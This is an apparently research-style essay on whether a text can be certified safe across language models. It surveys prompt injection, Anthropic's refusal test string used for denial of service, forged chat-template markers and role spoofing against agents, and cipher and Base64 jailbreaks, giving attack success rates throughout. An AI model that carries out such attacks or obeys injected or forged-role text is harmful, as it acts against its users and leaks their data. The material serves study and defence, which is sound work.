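# Can a text be certified safe independent of the model that reads it?

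## What it would mean to certify a text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build these models into email assistants, coding tools and web browsers, where they read documents that the user may never look at. Nearly all of this text only informs the model's answer, but a small part changes what the model does next, sometimes against the user's wishes. People who run these systems would like to check a document once and then trust it, and antivirus software offers something close to that for files. Text is harder to certify because the same characters can be meaningless to one model and an instruction that another follows.

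Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to publish in its documentation a test string of about a hundred letters, digits and underscores that made Claude stop answering. Anthropic's service sometimes cuts off an answer for policy reasons, and the string let developers test whether their applications could handle this. It also worked when someone other than the developer supplied it. Nick Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could plant it: a support ticket in a searchable archive, the output of a tool, or a chat that several people share. An application that resends the whole conversation with each new message would keep failing until someone removed the string. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post whose stated author is an AI agent running on Claude, describes scheduled sessions that failed whenever they fetched a Wikipedia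 talk page where someone had left the string, a problem that took twelve hours to diagnose.

The string had a special meaning only for Anthropic's models, so, as Frichette points out, a reaction to it revealed that an application ran on Claude. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists the string. The string itself has not changed, so anyone who labelled it dangerous in 2025, or safe after trying it on a rival model, was describing how a particular system responded to the text rather than the text itself.

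### What does the reading

Anthropic attributes refusals of this type to classifiers, separate programs that cut off a response when they detect a policy violation. In the two other kinds of refusal it lists, an input check returns an error code or the model itself declines in ordinary words. So the string probably took effect outside Claude's weights, the numbers set by training that people usually mean by "the model".

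The software that fetches a page mattered too. The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of a blog to try to reduce machine-written spam. Aphyr found that Claude ignored the string in page headers and ordinary paragraphs and reacted only when it was inside the HTML tag for computer code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one, so Aphyr expected the change to take some days to work. These are one person's trials, and they don't show why the tag mattered.

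A single request can pass through two models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets safeguards for each model individually, and that a developer can ask the service to run a declined request on another Claude model within the same call. If the first model had already begun to stream an answer, the second continues from the partial text. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model. A developer who tested a document only on the first model has not tested how the second handles it. Anthropic allows developers to name the substitutes explicitly, and one reason to do so is to know which other models to test.

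*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's products as systems that include memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as a model. In this section, "the reader" means the whole system that processes a text: a particular model version, the software that prepares the model's input, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools and permissions, and whatever else is in the context at that moment. A text is inert for a reader that handles it only as data, and active for a reader whose behaviour it changes against the user's wishes.

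### Tokens, agents and attacks

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and gives each one a number. All language models, including chat models, continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates*. A conversation therefore reaches the model as one long sequence, with markers that show which parts come from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The chat template is the fixed format for placing those markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B have different templates even though they share a base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while Zephyr-7B puts a label for the speaker's role before each turn.

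The markers label the text but do not isolate any of it. In *SoK*, a survey of attack techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace the whole problem to this design, in which any sequence of tokens in the model's context can in principle influence its next action.

That matters most for agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that "agent" has no settled definition and uses "a system that uses external tools" as a working description. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to search the web, run code or send a message. Text enters an agent by many routes. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, lists retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories, installed skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), tool descriptions and messages from other agents.

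Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them even though its user did not give them. Many authors call this the indirect form and also count a direct form, in which the user types a prompt meant to override the application's own rules. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates the direct form to September 2022 and the indirect form to 2023. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People often confuse injections with jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis offer a workable test, which is whether the prompt overrides someone else's legitimate instructions (an injection) or attacks the model's safety training (a jailbreak). Making a translation tool write computer code, for example, is an injection, though it breaks no safety rule. A forbidden request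 sent to a model with no system prompt can only be a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

Certification here concerns text that acts on the model, and neither term covers text whose content is dangerous to people. Instructions for making a poison are as harmful on paper as on a screen, and whether to allow them is a question about human readers. A person would ignore a line in an email that asks an assistant to forward the inbox, but an assistant may comply.

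### Safety as a relation

The same text can affect one reader and not another, so a claim that a text x is safe must specify the reader R. It must also specify a probability limit, because models usually choose each token partly at random, and the same model can ignore a text on one reading and obey it on the next. Let p(x, R) be the probability that R, on one reading of x, takes an action that its user would not want and that it would not have taken without x. Then Safe(x, R) means that p(x, R) is below a stated limit.

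A definition of a safe text has to include what the user wants. *ARGUS* defines an attack as successful if the planted text changes the agent's next action in a way that matters for the task. This works when someone has already identified the planted text. But users often want a whole document to change what the agent does. For example, an approved invoice should lead to a payment.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, show that whether an assistant should reply to an email can depend on what the user asked for. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that somebody had authorised the assistant to act or made a neutral request. The assistant received each email under two user instructions, one asking only for a summary and one asking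 it to reply where appropriate. Sending a reply was right only under the second instruction. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, replied to at least 97 percent of the emails when the user had allowed replies, and to about half when the user had asked only for a summary.

In the same paper, two of Meta's injection detectors were given only the emails and told the versions apart about as well as guessing would (their AUROC, the standard score for such sorting, was 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the emails contained none of the phrases that such detectors learn to spot. The design of the experiment is stronger evidence, because the same email should produce a reply under one instruction and none under the other, and no function of the email alone can return both answers.

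Researchers usually estimate p through the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31 on the same model. The newer method's score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's was based on a single response. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

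A document in circulation is like a repeated attack. If the chance p that an assistant misbehaves after reading it is one in a thousand, and a thousand assistants open the file independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 63 percent. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded adds its own error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both fail half the time, but a judge with 80 percent accuracy puts their failure rates at 0.46 and 0.60, only because it makes different errors on each system's answers.

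With the relation in place, four claims that people run together under the word "safe" come apart.

| Claim | Form | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for one reader | Safe(x, R₁) | Repeated trials on R₁ |
| Safe for a tested list | Safe(x, R) for each of R₁ … Rₙ | The same trials on every member |
| Safe for a defined class | Safe(x, R) for every R that has property C | An argument from C, since most members remain untested |
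| Safe for every possible reader | Safe(x, R) for all R | Nothing, because it is false |

Trials support the first two claims only up to a limit. Three hundred clean readings are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of about 1 percent. The step from the second claim to the third is larger, and no number of trials justifies it without some reason to think that the untested readers resemble the tested ones. In 2025 a tester could have run Anthropic's string through a dozen models from other companies, found nothing, and been right about all twelve, but still been wrong to certify it "safe for commercial chat models" because the test left out Anthropic's own models.

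### Every possible reader

The fourth claim fails for every text. For any text x and any well-behaved reader R₀ with a permission it could misuse, such as permission to delete files, we can build a new reader Rₓ that compares each incoming document with x. Rₓ deletes the user's files if the document is x, and otherwise does exactly what R₀ would do. Then Safe(x, Rₓ) is false. This construction works for any x, so no text is safe for all readers, not even a shopping list or a blank page.

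Rₓ is easy to write but hard to detect, because it passes every test that leaves out x and there are too many possible texts to test them all. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows around 10²⁵⁰ texts of just fifty tokens.

Still, the result is trivial, because the instruction is in the reader. The shopping list serves only as a trigger, and any other text would have worked. Anthropic's string was a real device of roughly this kind with a benign purpose, and its effect came from an arrangement the company had made in advance. Training can also attach an effect to a phrase, by design or by sabotage. By contrast, an English request for an assistant to forward the inbox contains its own instruction, which any reader that understands English can recover. A message in cipher is somewhere between the two, since the reader must already know how to decode it.

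Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, teach them to follow requests in ordinary language, and connect them to similar tools. The resulting readers have more in common than programs drawn at random from all possible programs would, so it is reasonable to ask the third question, about a class of real readers, and to expect an answer that depends on the text.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of the kind they study without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email may state that the head of department has approved a refund. The true and forged versions can match word for word, so an agent that cannot check the claim cannot tell them apart. Whether the head approved the refund is a fact about the department that cannot be determined from the text or the model.

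### From characters to action

An injected instruction has to get through four steps to become active. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for the reader's assistant to send a customer list to an outside address.

1. Encoding: the software that opens the file has to extract the line, and the tokenizer has to turn it into tokens that preserve it.
2. Decoding: the model has to recover what the tokens mean, which is easy for plain English and may be impossible for an unfamiliar cipher.
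3. Being taken as an instruction: the model has to treat the line as an order addressed to it, and not as something the invoice happens to contain.
4. Action with permission: the agent needs access to the customer list and a way to send it out.

Damianakis and Psounis divide the middle of this sequence into six decisions the model makes: whether it can read the text, who the text comes from, whether it is an order and how it relates to earlier orders, whether the stated reasons are good enough, whether the request fits the role or scene the model takes itself to be in, and what form the answer should take. This is a simplified description of the model's behaviour, not of what happens inside the network. An attacker can target each decision separately without changing the request, for instance by making the text look like a system message or by inventing an urgent reason for the request.

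The probability that a line takes effect is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If any step has probability zero, the line has no effect. An agent that can't send anything out can't leak the customer list, even if the model obeys every time, so limits on permissions can protect a whole class of readers at once. Anthropic's string required fewer steps. If a classifier recognised it, as seems likely, Claude never had to understand it or accept it as an order, and the only permission involved was the power to end the conversation.

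An ASR of zero does not show at which step the attacks failed. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, uses a language model as a judge to read each run and label what happened to the planted text. The labels separate runs in which the agent followed the text, resisted it, had it in context but never mentioned it in its reasoning, or never had it in context. The third label, "no observable engagement", is cautious because a model's written reasoning need not mention everything that influenced it. If the agent understood the text and rejected it, the attack was stopped by a defence. No defence was involved if the text never arrived or the model could not decode it, and the same attack may succeed with a better file converter or a more capable model.

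## How the same characters become different input

Security engineers knew this problem long before language models existed. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input, and two parsers for the same format can read one file differently. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith) describes a case in Android, which used one parser to verify an app package and another to unpack it. The verifier misread a very large value in a length field as negative, so it looked for the app's data in the wrong place. An attacker could build a package in which the verifier checked harmless bytes while the unpacker extracted malicious ones.

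Websites have a similar weakness. A front-end server often forwards requests to a back-end server one after another, and each server has to work out where one request ends and the next begins. *HTTP request smuggling*, a guide from the web security company PortSwigger, explains that if the two servers disagree, the back-end can treat part of an attacker's request as the start of the next one. Engineers are still closing gaps of this kind. Schwartz (2026), for example, adds requirements to HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's protocol from the 1990s.

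*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalised the attack, which starts by giving two parsers the same input and comparing the structures they build. For simple formats, it is possible to prove that two grammars define the same language. No general procedure can decide this for more complex formats, so *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* advises designers to avoid such formats wherever security depends on two parsers agreeing. Nobody has a grammar for what a language model does with English, so comparisons between two models have to rely on tests.

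### What the page software passes on

Two readers can differ before the tokenizer runs, because other software first turns the web page or invoice into a string.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied injections that people have planted on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Most of the injections are crude, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the total. The most common template tells an AI reader to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. About half of the injections are in response headers, the lines a server sends before the page. Software that passes only the page's text to a model discards these headers, so the model never receives the instructions in them.

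Khodayari and colleagues tested which injections work by sampling 100 distinct ones and having 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 1,300 runs per form.

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
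| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML formatting hides many of the planted instructions from human readers, for example by giving the text the same colour as the background. A model that receives the HTML can detect this from the markup. Converting the page to plain text removes the markup, so the hidden instruction looks like any other line.

The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some models failed on pages that exceeded the length they can process. Plain text and snapshots are easier to compare because few runs of either kind failed, and their rates still differ by more than three to one. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the form of the page mattered more than model size alone. Their totals don't establish this, because small models followed 4.2 percent of injections and medium-sized ones 0.6 percent, a spread at least as wide.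 The two factors also compound, since small models reading plain text followed 8.0 percent. These results are for summaries, and an agent with tools may behave differently.

### From a string to vectors

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes one of the most common methods, byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings, including most ciphertext and invisible characters, break into many short ones.

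Developers use different collections and vocabulary sizes, so their tokenizers cut the same text in different places. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares tokenization in two classifiers that screen text for harmful content. A random sequence of 20 tokens from the first, built on a small model called DeBERTa, became about 35 tokens in the second, Meta's Llama Guard. The difference may be smaller for ordinary prose, such as a typical email. A tokenizer can also change within one product line. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the updated tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

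Each token's number selects a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, from a table that the model learned in training. The model computes with these vectors and never receives the characters. Two models that share a tokenizer therefore start from different vectors for the same text, because each has its own table.

The developer reserves some tokens for the markers of the chat template instead of creating them by merging, and each reserved token has its own vector. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. It can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both versions decode to the same text. Whoever runs the server controls the tokenizer settings that determine which version the model receives.

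### Forged markers

An attacker who can write into a web page or a tool result can also type the characters of a marker. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put a malicious instruction in a tool result and wrapped it in the target model's own markers so that it seemed to come from the user. They tested this attack on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. In InjecAgent, an agent reads one poisoned tool result, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete multi-step tasks and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

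On AgentDojo, the forged markers raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 5.18 to 32.05 percent. On InjecAgent, they raised it from 15.13 to 45.90 percent. When Chang and colleagues used the markers to fake a longer conversation in which the user and the assistant seemed to have already agreed on the malicious step, the InjecAgent average reached 52.33 percent.

The effect depended heavily on which model family's markers were used. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, never followed the plain instruction on InjecAgent. It followed 57.2 percent of instructions in its own markers and at most 0.3 percent in any other family's markers. OpenAI's GPT-oss followed none of the instructions in GLM's markers, so a tester who had only GPT-oss would have called those tool results harmless. Other families' markers weakened the attack on Meta's Llama-4. The plain instruction worked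 in 50.1 percent of cases, and the same instruction in those markers worked in 14.0 to 40.5 percent.

A forged marker has two properties that could explain this, its visible text and its reserved token. *ChatInject* changed both together.

### One text, two sets of tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two properties by holding the characters fixed and changing only the tokens. They tested four families of open models on InjecAgent. Each tool result contained a forged block that closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and reopened the user's turn. They presented this block in three ways.

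- Reserved: each forged marker arrives as its reserved token, which is what happens by default in vLLM, a widely used program for running open models.
- Split: each forged marker arrives as several ordinary tokens.
- Matched: the markers keep their reserved tokens, but some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in extra pieces, so that the total number of tokens equals that of Split.

Matched is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which might disturb the model by themselves. They turned out to matter very little. The success rates for Reserved and Matched never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, in line with earlier work cited by Zhan and colleagues, in which a Qwen model kept 93.4 percent of its performance on text cut up at random. What remains is the value of the reserved token to the attacker, which they call the identity gap:

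Identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

The table gives the results for attacks that call a harmful tool, as percentages of 400 cases averaged over several runs. For the "plain words" column, the attacker wrote role labels in ordinary language instead of using markers.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain words | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
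| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |

For attacks that steal data, the gaps in the first three families were 50, 66 and 39 points. On Llama-3.1, changing one tokenizer setting cut the attack's success rate from 98 percent to 40 percent, with the same weights and the same characters. The difference would not appear in the logs, because they record the string and not the tokens. A certificate that specifies the text and the model but not the tokenizer's settings would therefore cover two systems that behave very differently.

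Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points for harmful tools and about zero for data theft, because it responds mainly to the visible text of the markers. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and made little difference on the other families. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, the success rate of the split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while that of the reserved ones rose slightly, and the gap grew to 49.8 points. The model seems to need its reasoning to work out from the text that a new turn has begun, whereas the reserved token requires no such inference.

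Deng and colleagues had earlier compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found no effect: the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool moved only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues repeated that measurement and got nearly the same result. But both groups kept only cases where the attack already worked, and in all of Zhan and colleagues' cases the probability started above 99 percent, too close to its maximum to show much change. The same way of splitting reduced the rate of completed attacks by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1, the probability of calling the attacker's tool started lower and dropped by 40 points.

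### What the vector carries

Zhan and colleagues also kept the sequence of tokens the same and replaced only the vector at each marker. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2 percent of the time with the real marker, but 58.4 percent with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. The vector of a different reserved token gave 96.1 percent. The vector of the ordinary token nearest to the marker in the table gave 98.4 percent, so on this model a single ordinary token's vector can replace the marker's without weakening the attack. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary vectors fell six or seven points short of the real marker, but another reserved token's vector did not.

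The likely cause is instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model on conversations after it has learned from general text. In these conversations, the reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries, so the vector can become a signal that a new instruction is about to follow. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. None favoured the reserved marker before it, and all three did afterwards, though by very different amounts. The comparison used the scores that the models gave to the two tools' names, because untuned models don't finish their turns and can't complete the task.

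The effect also appears in longer tasks, but is smaller. On 409 pairings of a user task with an attack in AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for the larger Qwen3-32B.

### Why the standard setting does not close the gap

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that turns the strings of special tokens into ordinary tokens, which puts a reader in the Split condition. The option affects only tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers around tool calls and tool results, where an agent reads untrusted text. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, the option left such markers intact. A forged block made only of tool markers was a weaker attack than a forged system turn, but keeping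 the reserved tokens still gave the attacker an advantage of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models where they tried it.

*Nameless Tokenization* (2026), which also separates a marker's text from its reserved token, examines a simpler defence, a system-prompt instruction to treat the user's message as data. On some models, this instruction stops plain-text injections but not a forged turn.

A more thorough fix is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately and never produce a reserved token from the untrusted part. Zhan and colleagues built a version that changed no token in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, so it should have little effect on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can adapt by spelling the markers differently. Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings for each model, none of which contained a reserved token, and the best came within 1.6 to 12.2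 points of the undefended attack. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector lies close to the reserved one's.

On Llama-3.1, that substitute succeeded in 92.2 percent of cases, while no version that merely misspelled the marker exceeded 59 percent. The most dangerous spelling for this model therefore no longer looks like a marker, so neither a person inspecting the document nor a filter based on the template would have grounds to flag it. Finding it requires the model's own table of vectors, and a token close to the marker in one model's table may not be close in another's.

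All these experiments concern open models that people run on their own servers. A company that sells access to a model over the internet controls the tokenizer and can refuse or split every reserved marker in an incoming message.

### Fake markers in ordinary tokens

Splitting the markers does not protect such services completely. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested current commercial models against role spoofing, their name for an attack in which text from elsewhere passes for a message from the user. Forged markers could reach the models only as ordinary tokens. The injections faked a whole exchange in which the assistant seemed to have answered already and the user seemed to have made a new request.

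Because a model may refuse a harmful task no matter who requests it, Edelman and colleagues also measured how often each model complied when the real user made the request. On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8 percent of real requests and 47.8 percent of forged ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6 and 29.7 percent, a negligible difference. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted best, but it still complied with forged requests at 63 percent of its rate for real ones. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5 percent of the time. These tests favoured the attacker, who could insert any text into a tool result without the software altering it.

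These figures seem to conflict with the large drop that Zhan and colleagues found when they split the markers, but the two groups tested different models and attacks. Zhan and colleagues used one short forged block, while Edelman and colleagues imitated both the markers and a real user's writing style, which models also use to infer who is speaking. Both results can hold if the reserved token is a strong signal but a good enough imitation can work without it.

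Edelman and colleagues isolated the effect of markers by filling conversations with random web text, so that the wording didn't reveal the speaker. They then asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash often answered incorrectly when fake markers surrounded the snippet, although misleading wording alone hardly ever fooled it. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading wording. Training against one weakness did little to reduce the other. After the researchers trained an open Qwen model to resist misleading wording, fake markers in Qwen's own format still fooled it.

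Fake markers can work even if they don't belong to the target model. In an informal test that Dave Fisher reported on the forum LessWrong, a tool result told Claude Opus 5 to reply with a nonsense word. Claude never followed the plain instruction. It followed the instruction in 33 percent of trials when generic fake tags surrounded it, and in 83 percent when a forged header in the format of Meta's Llama 3 replaced those tags. The same wording without any tags again had no effect. There is no obvious reason for Claude to have a reserved token for Meta's header, so the header's visible form probably caused the effect.

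Fisher ran only about six trials per condition. A difference between zero and five out of six is unlikely to be chance, but a difference between zero and two could easily be. Fisher also found four bugs in the scoring and design and had to rescore the saved answers. At most, the test shows that GLM-4.5's insensitivity to other families' markers is not a general rule.

The format of a tool result can prevent the attack even on a model that a fake marker can fool. AgentDojo normally passes tool results to the model in YAML, a text format for structured data, and the software rewrites some characters in the process. Edelman and colleagues could not make their attack work on Claude Opus 5 in YAML. When they switched the tool results to JSON and adapted the attack to its rules for quotation marks and line breaks, Claude carried out 27.3 percent of the forged requests, compared with 32.7 percent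 of real ones. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable in both formats. A developer who tested Claude with YAML and later changed to JSON would have to run the test again.

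## Text that only some models can decode

Base64 is a standard way to write computer data in ordinary letters and digits. An English sentence in Base64 looks like a long random password. Suppose an attacker puts a Base64 instruction on a web page, and two models receive the characters intact. One model may decode the instruction and act on it, while the weaker model is unaffected because it can't decode the text, not because of its safety training.

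### Decoding and obeying

A simple version of the earlier four-step chain has only two factors, ability and obedience:

P(active) = P(decoded) × P(obeyed if decoded)

P(decoded) is the probability that the model recovers enough of the instruction to act on it, and P(obeyed if decoded) is the probability that it then acts on it. The numbers in the following example are invented. "Hardened" means that the developer has trained the model to ignore such instructions.

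| Invented model | P(decoded) | P(obeyed if decoded) | P(active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Strong and hardened | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A tester who ran the text 100 times on each model would expect about three successes on the weak model and two on the hardened one, too small a difference to tell them apart. If each model had a successor that was just as obedient but could decode everything, the weak model's rate would rise from 3 to 60 percent, while the hardened model's would stay at 2 percent. A low score is therefore a useful guide to a successor only if it comes from resistance and the successor's training preserves that resistance.

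The benchmark paper *AgentDojo* (2024) notes that less capable agents often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection succeeds. In one task, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. Agents often managed only one of the two.

### Early cipher attacks

Most evidence on decoding comes from jailbreak research, where the user writes the encoded text and wants the model to answer it. A model decodes an instruction planted in a document the same way, although it may respond differently to the decoded text.

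Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, encoded 50 harmful requests in various ways and gave them to four models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model decoded correctly, followed by the percentage that produced an unsafe answer. ROT-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Word substitution replaces some words with others and gives the model the list of replacements.

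| Encoding | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100 / 10 | 86 / 46 | 78 / 44 | 0 / 16 |
| ROT-13 | 98 / 24 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Word substitution | 98 / 40 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 90 / 88 |
| Word substitution, then reversed words | 92 / 78 | 2 / 24 | 8 / 46 | 0 / 46 |

Gemini gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of ROT-13 requests, but this is not evidence of resistance because it decoded none of them. GPT-4o's higher rate of 10 percent on Base64 is better evidence of resistance because it decoded every request. Handa and colleagues think developers had already included common encodings such as Base64 in safety training.

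Reversing the words on top of the substitution raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 40 to 78 percent. The rate fell on the three weaker models, which could hardly decode the combination.

The table also has entries that the formula would rule out if "decoded" meant a perfect transcript. Llama-3.1-8B decoded none of the layered requests correctly, yet gave unsafe answers to 46 percent of them. Handa and colleagues read some of the responses and found that a model could recover part of a sentence and infer the rest. The test may also have contributed to the unsafe answers recorded. The researchers added a sentence to nudge the model toward an unsafe answer, and the judge only labelled responses safe or unsafe, so an unsafe answer to a misread request may have counted as a success.

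Models guess at missing words because they use the patterns of English as well as the cipher's rule. In a separate test, Handa and colleagues replaced the letters of harmless sentences with random ones before encoding them, and the decoding rate of GPT-4o and Gemini fell by an average of 22.75 percent. *CipherBank* (2025) also found that models generally decoded structured text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than made-up private records. Testing a model with random strings may therefore underestimate how well it would decode an instruction written in plain English before encoding.

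Most of these attacks used ciphers of fixed difficulty. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, instead taught models an invented letter code within the conversation and varied how many letters it changed. On Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked best at intermediate settings. The models mostly refused when the code changed only a few letters, and produced jumbled text when it changed nearly all of them. The attack could therefore fail either because a model recognised the request or because it could not use the code.

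The attack succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 86.3 percent of 320 harmful requests, where success means that at least one of 20 attempts, each with a different random code, produced a harmful answer. Sonnet also failed on the most difficult codes. Huang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could devise codes that no current model can learn but a future one can, so a text could have no effect on any model available when someone checks it but work on a later one.

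They also found that models scored lower on a general knowledge test when they took it in code, and that harder codes lowered scores more. They attribute this to translation using up capacity that the model needs for other things, including recognising harmful requests. If so, the two factors in the formula are not independent. A harder code lowers P(decoded) but raises P(obeyed if decoded). A stronger model may then decode a given text more often but also be better at refusing it once it has decoded it, and we can't tell from the formula alone which effect will be larger.

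### What newer models can decode

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested invented letter codes on more recent models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly produced gibberish, and the attack never succeeded on them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five trials. GPT-5.5 did so in one of five trials and used the code to write refusals in the other four.

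GPT-4.1's lower attack success rate doesn't show that it is safer than GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 replied in gibberish, so a tester can't learn from its replies what it would do with a request it understood. GPT-5.5's refusals show that it could use the code and usually declined, though five trials are too few to estimate its attack success rate precisely.

Rivasseau concludes that the attack needs a sufficiently powerful model. That may be true of these codes and prompts, but Huang and colleagues had already taught simpler codes to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku in 2024. If a model responds with gibberish, one way of teaching it the code has failed, but a more patient attacker might find another that works.

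Rivasseau ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first wrote the request out in plain English, and their safety training then worked. This fits the idea that translating and judging a request compete for capacity, since reasoning lets the model do one after the other. It also means that whether a text is safe can depend on the reasoning setting as well as the model. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was the first Anthropic model to return an error when a developer tried to turn reasoning off.

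The most systematic measurements of decoding come from Anthropic. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models. They used harmless biology questions, so there was little reason to refuse and a wrong answer usually meant that the jailbreak had got in the way. For each model they computed the share of its normal accuracy that it lost:

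Relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy)

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy across all jailbreaks and five sets of questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when it could reason at length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku fell from 64.6 to 39.1 percent correct, and Opus 4.6 fell from 92.4 to 87.3 percent.

Much of the difference came from decoding. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Across the transcripts, success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the questions (r = 0.793, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or injected instructions reduced accuracy only slightly on any model stronger than Haiku, while the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually as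 models got stronger. The stronger models had essentially mastered Base64 and Morse code, but a few ciphers still greatly reduced every model's accuracy.

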